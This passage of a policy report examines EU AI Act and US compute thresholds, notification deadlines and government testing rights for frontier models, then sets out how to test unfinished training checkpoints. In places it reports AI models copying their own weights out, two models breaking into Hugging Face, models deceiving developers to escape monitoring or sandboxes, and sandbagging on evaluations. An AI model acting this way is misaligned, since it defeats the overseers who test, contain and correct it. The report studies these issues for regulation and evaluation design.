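An unplanned crossing gives the Commission much less warning. The lab might have meant to stop at 9 × 10^24 operations, on day 13, but let the run continue without thinking about the threshold. It would then cross on day 14.5 and have until about day 28.5 to report. By then the total would be about 2 × 10^25, nearly double the threshold. This is the latest deadline the law could allow. If the managers decided on day 13 to continue long enough to cross, they knew then that the run would reach the threshold, and the deadline would be day 27.

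As clusters grow, developers can also do more computation within the fixed two-week period. A lab with ten times as many chips would cross 10^25 on the second day and pass 10^26 before the two-week deadline to notify. For clusters of that size, the rule gives early warning only if developers notify based on their plans.

### What a notification contains

The Commission asks that a notification give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it. The developer does not have to send the weights or any test results unless it wants to contest the classification.

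Erben and colleagues recommended asking for more information, including the chips assigned to each phase, the expected utilisation, and a training timeline with milestones. They also proposed follow-up reports when training ends and when the model is final. A timeline would be particularly useful to a testing body, because officials who have only a compute figure know that a large model is coming but not when there will be something worth testing.

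A model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the condition in Article 51, whether or not the developer has notified the Commission. Notification does not start a government test. Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

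Several of these duties apply well before launch. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run. It considers it a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if a model copies its own weights out of the company. On this reading, a developer has to protect its early checkpoints too. But the developer does the testing, and it can leave the most thorough tests until shortly before launch.

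### The powers to demand, test and fine

The AI Office can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may evaluate a model when documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the class. The AI Office therefore has a legal basis for testing a model that has crossed the threshold, but no deadline for doing so.

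Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, evaluators can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. They can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement. On paper, these powers are much stronger than the voluntary access that the American and British institutes rely on.

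Under Article 101, developers that break the rules or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A well-funded lab with no products may have almost no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, much less than the $86 million that the example lab spends on chips for one run. The power to recall a model would not deter such a lab much either, since it has nothing on sale.

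### The Code of Practice and its trigger points

Most of the detail on testing during development is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

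Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or its tools and permissions. The evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full assessment. The example lab might test a checkpoint after every 10^25 operations (about every two weeks) and again before it first connects the model to the internet.

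This is the closest EU rules come to using a checkpoint as a trigger, but the developer chooses the points, runs the tests and interprets the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet developers do not have to disclose them as decisions. The Code partly meets this objection for trigger points, because a developer must describe and justify them in its framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces risks.

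The company has to confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office a copy. If the example lab crossed the threshold unexpectedly and used all the time available, it would confirm its framework around day 56, shortly before the end of pretraining. If it notified the Commission on day 4, it would have to confirm the framework by day 32.

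A signatory has to provide evidence about the model itself later, in a model report that includes the results of its risk assessment. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory provides an interim report. A signatory that keeps postponing the launch also postpones this report, though it still has to test at its trigger points.

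### The condition of market placement

The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from this that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

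That reading is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training, when the model cannot yet be on any market. In its guidance for the Act's first months, the Commission addressed developers who were training or planning a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. The plan to launch therefore still matters, even though the trigger is a compute count, and a developer that says it has no such plan can argue that it owes no notification.

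The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A teacher model that a company uses to make a European product might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers develop its successor would.

The Act's preamble also has an exception for purely internal use, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026) takes a similar view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope.

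There is a good argument for the wider reading, since a model's risks do not depend on whether it is for sale. But this reading relies heavily on the preamble and on guidelines that do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The wider reading is most persuasive when a company already sells in Europe. Because the Commission treats everything from one pretraining run as the same model, a company that sells one version and keeps a stronger version in-house would have duties covering both. A lab outside the EU that sells nothing there and uses its models only for its own research could make a much better case that the Act does not apply to it.

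### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's December 2026 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also set up a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about an unreported training run.

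The incidents at OpenAI tested the system early. Two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

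Outsiders can learn little about notifications. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish them or the dates they arrive. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Without a list, outsiders cannot compare the models that developers have reported with those they are known to be training.

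The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this trigger. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. Article 52 still has the two-week deadline in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the Commission's website still gave the threshold as 10^25 operations in late November. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

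Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 operations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and feared that 10^25 would cover too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would cross 10^25 by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, depending on the method and date. The concern about regulators' capacity is reasonable, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

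But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so with the higher threshold the Commission would have had to find and designate them one by one. A low threshold also creates less work for the AI Office than the study implies, because officials can read a two-line notification without testing the model. The greater burden falls on developers, because the same threshold triggers all the duties of Article 55. If 10^25 required only a notification, and the full duties began in a higher tier, the Commission would keep its early warning while exempting most of the weaker models from those duties.

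## Reporting and testing triggers in United States law and policy

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Its rules for advanced models come from presidential orders, agreements with companies and, since 2025, state laws. Several of these use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which can determine which models a rule covers, when a duty begins, or both. A 2023 federal order used it for both. The state laws that followed use it mainly to select models, and many of their duties begin only at release.

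### The 2023 order and a reporting rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company had to report if it was developing, or intended to develop, a model that would take more than 10^26 operations to train. The reports covered current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of the company's own adversarial tests. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department had begun requiring these reports.

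The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Each report would have been due 15 days after the quarter ended. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

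Because developers had to report planned runs, the government could have had months of warning. A company that decided in May to start a run on 1 October would have reported it by 15 July, eleven weeks before training began. But a run planned at short notice could have gone unreported until well after it crossed the threshold. With 100,000 of the example lab's chips, a developer can reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If its managers had decided on 1 July to start on 5 July, the run would have crossed the threshold on 3 August, but the report would not have been due until 15 October. The EU's two-week deadline would have required notice by 15 July.

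The order and the proposed rule also had a hardware trigger. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second would have had to report it. The example lab would have stayed below both the training and hardware thresholds. The hardware trigger could still have caught some developers that the training trigger missed. If a company trained several models at 5 × 10^25 operations each, none would have crossed the 10^26 training threshold, but the cluster's owner would have had to report the cluster if it exceeded the hardware threshold.

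Neither trigger led to a government test. The Commerce Department would have received the results of the company's own tests, and outside testing depended on the voluntary agreements that CAISI's predecessor signed in 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. Since then, no US law or policy has given the federal government a routine right to advance notice of training runs.

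### California's SB 53

States filled part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to an earlier model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and later adds 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model during reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention synthetic data, but the EU requires developers to count the compute used to generate it.

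A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, intending to use enough compute to cross the threshold. It does not have to notify the state when this happens. Most of the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a lab can build, because investors could fund a training run of 10^26 operations at a company with no sales.

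A frontier developer must publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of a new or substantially changed frontier model by the time it releases the model to outsiders. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Sharing a model for evaluation does not count as release, so a company can give CAISI a model without having to publish anything.

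SB 53 also applies to models that a company does not release. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

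These summaries are unusual in American law because they do not depend on a plan to launch. They are weak evidence, however, because the developer decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary. The office has no power under the act to test the model and does not receive its weights or access to it. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, which may encourage companies to be more candid but prevents outside researchers from checking them.

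The state could also learn about an unreleased model through incident reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped its sandbox without injuring or deceiving anyone would probably not qualify.

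These requirements apply only to models above the compute threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the act did not require the release reports or the summaries on internal use to cover them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less open company could publish only what the act requires. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Changes would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

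### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered companies based partly on whether their spending on compute met a $100 million threshold, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments, which the legislature passed in 2026. The amendments replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold and removed the prohibition.

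New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely, including the summaries on internal use. It requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a statement of ownership. The department has experience supervising companies that would prefer to keep their records private, so it may eventually question developers more closely than California's emergency service does, though it will still rely on the companies' reports rather than run its own tests.

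### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy changed direction on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI. He had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May because he feared that it could make the United States lose ground to China, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The draft had given the government 90 days with a model before wider release, and the final order cut this to at most 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

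The order uses a measure of ability instead of a compute threshold. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to build classified tests of hacking skill and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can give the government early access to those models and then release them to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which use the early release to strengthen their defences.

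The order invites developers to work with the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" qualify, according to the text quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A developer could therefore submit a checkpoint halfway through training. But the order's public terms don't set a date, a number of operations or a stage of training at which it should do so, and the 30 days of access are counted back from a release.

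It is also less clear than with a compute threshold who will first know that a model qualifies. The developer may not know the classified threshold, and the NSA, which does, cannot measure the model until the developer comes forward. A company that suspects its model would qualify can delay having it measured for as long as it does not plan to release it to anyone.

The threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not become a covered model. CAISI can still examine such a model under its own agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, meaning giving models human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

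The framework that puts the order into practice was ready by early August. A White House official said that it had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The text was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to officials to ask how far industry had influenced it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer agrees to when it joins, or whether the framework sets any earlier point of contact than the order does.

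### The dispute over voluntary terms

In October the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's critique of the order. Her main objection is that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside this small group of agencies has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order also does not publicly define a covered model and gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is a considerable commercial advantage.

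Liu would keep the tests classified but add an independent assessor. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the research centres that work mainly for the federal government, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that this extra step would take time and resources.

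This would probably make mistakes in the tests easier to find. It would do less to make the tests independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessor and already funds much of the centres' work. Some secrecy is justified. If officials published the exact tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which hacking skills worry the NSA. The government could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the number of models that have qualified.

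An independent assessor would not affect the timing either. It would judge the models that developers bring in, and would be no better than the NSA at finding models that companies have not disclosed.

The administration justifies voluntary terms mostly by citing competition with China. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines. In remarks on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance defended working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

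Some evidence supports this view. Companies have voluntarily let CAISI carry out dozens of evaluations, often on model versions with fewer safeguards, which a reluctant company might not supply under a narrowly written law. The administration also finished a framework two months after the order was signed, while Congress has not passed a testing law in the three years since Executive Order 14110.

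But voluntary terms make the government's conduct hard to predict. In August, Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democratic senators complained about the Trump administration's "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may find an informal request as hard to refuse as a legal order, as OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 and the September request about British testers suggest. Under a statute, companies would at least know in advance what they must do and could challenge a demand in court.

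Voluntary access is least dependable when a company plans to use a model only for its own research, because the model has no customers whom a government test could reassure.

### The September accord on "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed further voluntary commitments. The terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that the companies promised protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

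The document, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense, as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The accord therefore seems to reach models in development. Protection against unintended access is particularly relevant to training, as OpenAI's incident nine days before the signing showed. But the commitments concern what companies do themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory does not have to open a model to government testers when the model reaches a particular size or ability.

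When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied that they were "outstanding people". On the Senate floor the same day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he doubted that companies preparing for some of the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves at the expense of their value. His concern applies even if the leaders have good character. An audit that a company commissions and pays for can be honest, but the company still chooses when the auditor comes and which models the auditor sees.

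### The bill that one senator stopped

Schatz was speaking in support of a bill that would have made testing mandatory. Earlier that day, Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill did not yet have a number, but *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

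The bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could issue binding technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call. They would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

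The bill's 45 days are a minimum, whereas the 30 days in Trump's order are a maximum, and the bill would make access mandatory. The trigger is still release, so a developer that never sets a release date would never have to give access. Only the bill's incident reports and safety plans might cover a model that stays inside the company.

Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, though he did not dispute that advanced AI is dangerous. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state rules, and warned against legislating in haste while competing with China. He is working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner said he had pared his bill down as far as possible.

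Other bills have selected models differently but kept the same timing. Warner's earlier bill, from July 2026, used capability instead of compute. It covered any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That wording could include a pretrained model that still lacks the post-training to make it dangerous, as well as efficient models that a 10^26-operation threshold would miss. A board based at NIST would have designed the tests and revised them periodically. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence, because the NSA would only have shared guidance about its findings and left the response to the developer. The government would still have had access before public release,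 however.

S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025, covers AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would forbid anyone to deploy such a system unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Deployment includes selling a model, giving others access to it and publishing it openly. On the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Josh Hawley, a Republican sponsor of S. 2938, again called for mandatory testing before deployment. Compulsory testing thus has support in both parties, although no single bill has yet gained a majority.

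### From the start of training to launch

The table lists the main triggers, including those no longer active. The developer is the first to know that a trigger has been met in every row except two. For computing clusters, the first to know is the cluster's owner, which may be a cloud company. Under Executive Order 14409, only the government can determine whether a model has qualified.

| Instrument and status | Quantity measured | Point at which it fires | Duty that follows | Deadline |
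|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and proposed rule, training (revoked 2025, never final) | Training compute | A current run above 10^26 operations, or one planned within six months | Report to Commerce | 15 days after the quarter ends |
| The same, hardware | Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Report to Commerce | 15 days after the quarter ends |
| SB 53, release (in force) | Training compute, to select models | First outside access to a new model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report | By the time of release |
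| SB 53, internal use (in force, large developers) | The company's own assessment of catastrophic risk | A date in the calendar | Send a summary to the state | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule |
| Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Hacking ability on classified tests | The NSA director's designation | Government test | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Warner's September bill (blocked) | A planned release | Release of a new frontier model | Government test | At least 45 days before release |

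In the two rows that lead to a government test, the timing is counted back from a release. Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 of the example lab's chips, which takes 58 days. Staff then use the model internally for 180 days, and on day 238 the company releases it to trusted partners and the public at the same time.

Under current rules, the company does not have to tell anyone when it crosses 10^26 operations on day 29. California may receive its first summary about the model's internal use around day 148, some three months after that use begins. If the company volunteers and the NSA director designates the model, government testing can start on day 208, when staff have already been using the model for 150 days.

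Warner's bill would have moved the start of testing to day 193 at the latest, only 15 days earlier. It would have made the test compulsory, a large change, but the company would have been using the model internally for 135 days by then. Biden's rule would not have led to a test, but officials could have known about the model before training began if the run was planned well ahead. With a requirement to report planned runs, testers would have known when to ask for access, and a bill like Warner's, with its deadline tied to internal use instead of release, would have given them a right to it.

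## What can be tested in an unfinished model

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggested testing for the most serious dangers at regular intervals during training, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that the law might require assessments partway through. A government with the right to test during training would be testing an unfinished model, which usually does worse than the final one. Judging danger from a checkpoint is hard because a low score may only mean that the model cannot yet use what it has learned.

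### Why a raw checkpoint does badly

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is weaker than the finished model partly because engineers have not yet lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. Engineers keep the rate high for most of pretraining so that the model learns quickly, but this also makes the weights keep overshooting their best values. When engineers lower the rate towards zero at the end, the weights settle and the model improves noticeably in a short time.

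The Japanese project LLM-jp, which publishes its whole training process, saw the effect in a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The team kept the learning rate constant on the main run and periodically copied the model (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*). On each copy they lowered the rate to zero over 100,000 steps, out of three million in that phase of training. The copies' test scores rose quickly once the rate began to fall, and the main run could continue unchanged.

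Researchers disagree about how uniform this gain is. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the rate cut prediction error by a constant 2.45% in models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. If the gain were the same for every model, testers could calculate it without lowering the rate. But *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found consistently larger gains in larger models, so a correction based on small models could be too small for a frontier model. Lowering the rate on a copy of the model and testing that copy is safer than calculating a correction.

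A raw checkpoint also follows instructions badly, so its score depends heavily on how the tester presents the task. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked pretrained models to fix real software bugs. One Qwen model fixed 4% of a sample of 100 bugs when it had to write every step in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it could reason in ordinary text and mark its commands with simple tags. A tester who tried only JSON would have greatly underestimated the model's programming ability.

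Finally, the checkpoint lacks post-training. On the full set of 500 bugs, the Qwen model fixed 34% before post-training and 49% after it, and a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi went from 38% to 74%. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of post-training, because Qin and colleagues used different software to run the pretrained and finished models. Much of the difference came from attempts that the pretrained models did not complete. The pretrained Xiaomi model submitted no change to the code in 35% of its attempts, compared with under 2% for the finished one.

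The gap is much smaller for factual knowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with the best post-trained models built with the same pretraining compute. The pretrained models came close to the post-trained ones on a broad test of academic knowledge, but were far behind on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Testing a checkpoint is therefore a fairer measure of what a model knows about pathogens than of whether it can carry out a cyberattack over many steps.

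### A test in six steps

There is no standard procedure for testing an unfinished model, but the research suggests a workable one. The table shows the procedure for the example lab, which tests its checkpoint from day 14.5, when the run crosses 10^25 operations. The lab's cluster costs $960,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

| Step | Cost to the example lab | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the checkpoint | Storage for one more copy | The developer, at a point that a government could name |
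| Finish a short copy of the run | 5 hours to 3.6 days of the whole cluster, or $0.2 million to $3.5 million | In practice the developer, which has the training data and code |
| Add light instruction training | Minutes of cluster time, plus the work of preparing examples | Anyone with the weights, or with remote permission to fine-tune |
| Elicit the model's best performance | Mostly skilled staff time | The developer or an experienced outside evaluator |
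| Test for dangerous capabilities | Days for automated tests, up to a couple of weeks with experts | The developer, an outside evaluator or a government |
| Add a margin for later training | Little beyond analysis | Someone who knows the plan for the rest of the run |

Test results can depend on the choice of checkpoint, because developers change the training data during training. Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints of a single model. It fixed 10% of the bugs at the end of the second stage of pretraining. During the third stage, the developers added records of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts, and by the end of that stage it fixed 27%. Two further stages raised the score only to 31%. A rule based only on the number of training operations could select a checkpoint from just before such a change. Testers should therefore see the plan for the training data before they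 test, and test again after any large change in the data.

To finish the copy, engineers train it on more data while lowering its learning rate to zero. They disagree on how much data this takes. *WSM* (2025) reports an experiment that used 100 billion extra tokens on a checkpoint already trained on 7 trillion, or 1.4% more. The OpenEuroLLM study lowered the rate over the last 20% of each run. The example lab's checkpoint has been trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, so it would need about 0.12 trillion more at the first share and 2.1 trillion more at the second. The range of costs in the table is based on these two amounts.

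An outsider with several checkpoints but no training data could try averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averages closely tracked the performance of runs whose learning rate fell faster. That result came from a speech-recognition model, so testers would need to confirm that it holds for a large language model.

Light instruction training takes little compute in comparison. Training the example model on a billion tokens of questions and good answers takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or about two and a half minutes on the whole cluster. The examples should teach the model to attempt tasks and use tools, and should leave out refusals, which would hide what it can do. Full reinforcement learning takes far longer, so a model given only light training will still fall short of the finished one.

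Testers can also skip this step and adapt the test to the raw model. Qin and colleagues showed each model the first three steps of another model's attempt and let it continue. This ranked the models in the same order as testing them after light instruction training, so this method may be enough for comparing checkpoints. But the borrowed steps give the model some help, such as a look at the relevant files, so the test is slightly easier than one the model starts alone.

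To elicit a model's capabilities, testers should try several prompts and tools and allow repeated attempts. One pretrained model in the bug-fixing study succeeded 7% of the time on a single try, but it fixed 24% of the bugs at least once in eight tries and none of the bugs on all eight. The 24% figure may be more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can often check immediately whether an attempt worked. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommended using the best available enhancements in any test for dangerous capabilities and treating even that result as a lower bound.

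Some models can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could avoid detection when told to sandbag in tests. METR warned in its report on DeepSeek and Qwen models that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging. An unexpected drop in score between two checkpoints is therefore a reason to investigate.

Tests range from quick question sets to long exercises with human experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading developers, says mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of whether a model can get past a specific obstacle to building a weapon take a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations, in which novices work through a substitute for a dangerous task with and without a model's help, are too expensive to repeat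 at every checkpoint.

Quick tests should include some agent tasks. Qin and colleagues followed a model that gained more than 4 percentage points at fixing bugs during the last third of the training stage that introduced agent records. Its average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics and code rose by less than a tenth of a point over the same period, so a government using only those tests would have missed the improvement.

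### How well early results predict later ones

Testers have to forecast abilities to set the margin in the last step. Much of the early research used public series of checkpoints, because few companies let outsiders study their own. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) used five model families, including Pythia, with eight sizes and eight checkpoints for each, and OLMo, with checkpoints from 4 billion to 3 trillion tokens.

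Researchers have studied why prediction error falls so smoothly with compute while scores on individual skills are hard to forecast. For about 90% of the questions in one science test, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer had a strong positive correlation with compute. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong answer choices, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as either right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

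Suppose, for example, that more training raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model's answer changes from right to wrong, even though the right answer has become more probable. Testers who want to follow a trend across checkpoints should therefore record the probabilities as well as the final answers, which they can do only if the developer gives them access to the probabilities.

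That does not help with a task that the model fails completely. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tried to solve this problem by fine-tuning small models on tasks where the models scored no better than chance. Fine-tuning brought out the skill at a smaller scale than usual, and in some cases the researchers could predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have it. The example lab's pretraining ends at about four times the compute of its day-14.5 checkpoint, so such a forecast might just cover the rest of pretraining. For dangerous skills, however, the method requires training a model on dangerous material, which is itself hazardous.

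By late 2025, forecasts of ordinary skills had become fairly accurate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Over 12 tests the average error was 2 percentage points, though it reached nearly 6 on school mathematics problems. A second version of the formula separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

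−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

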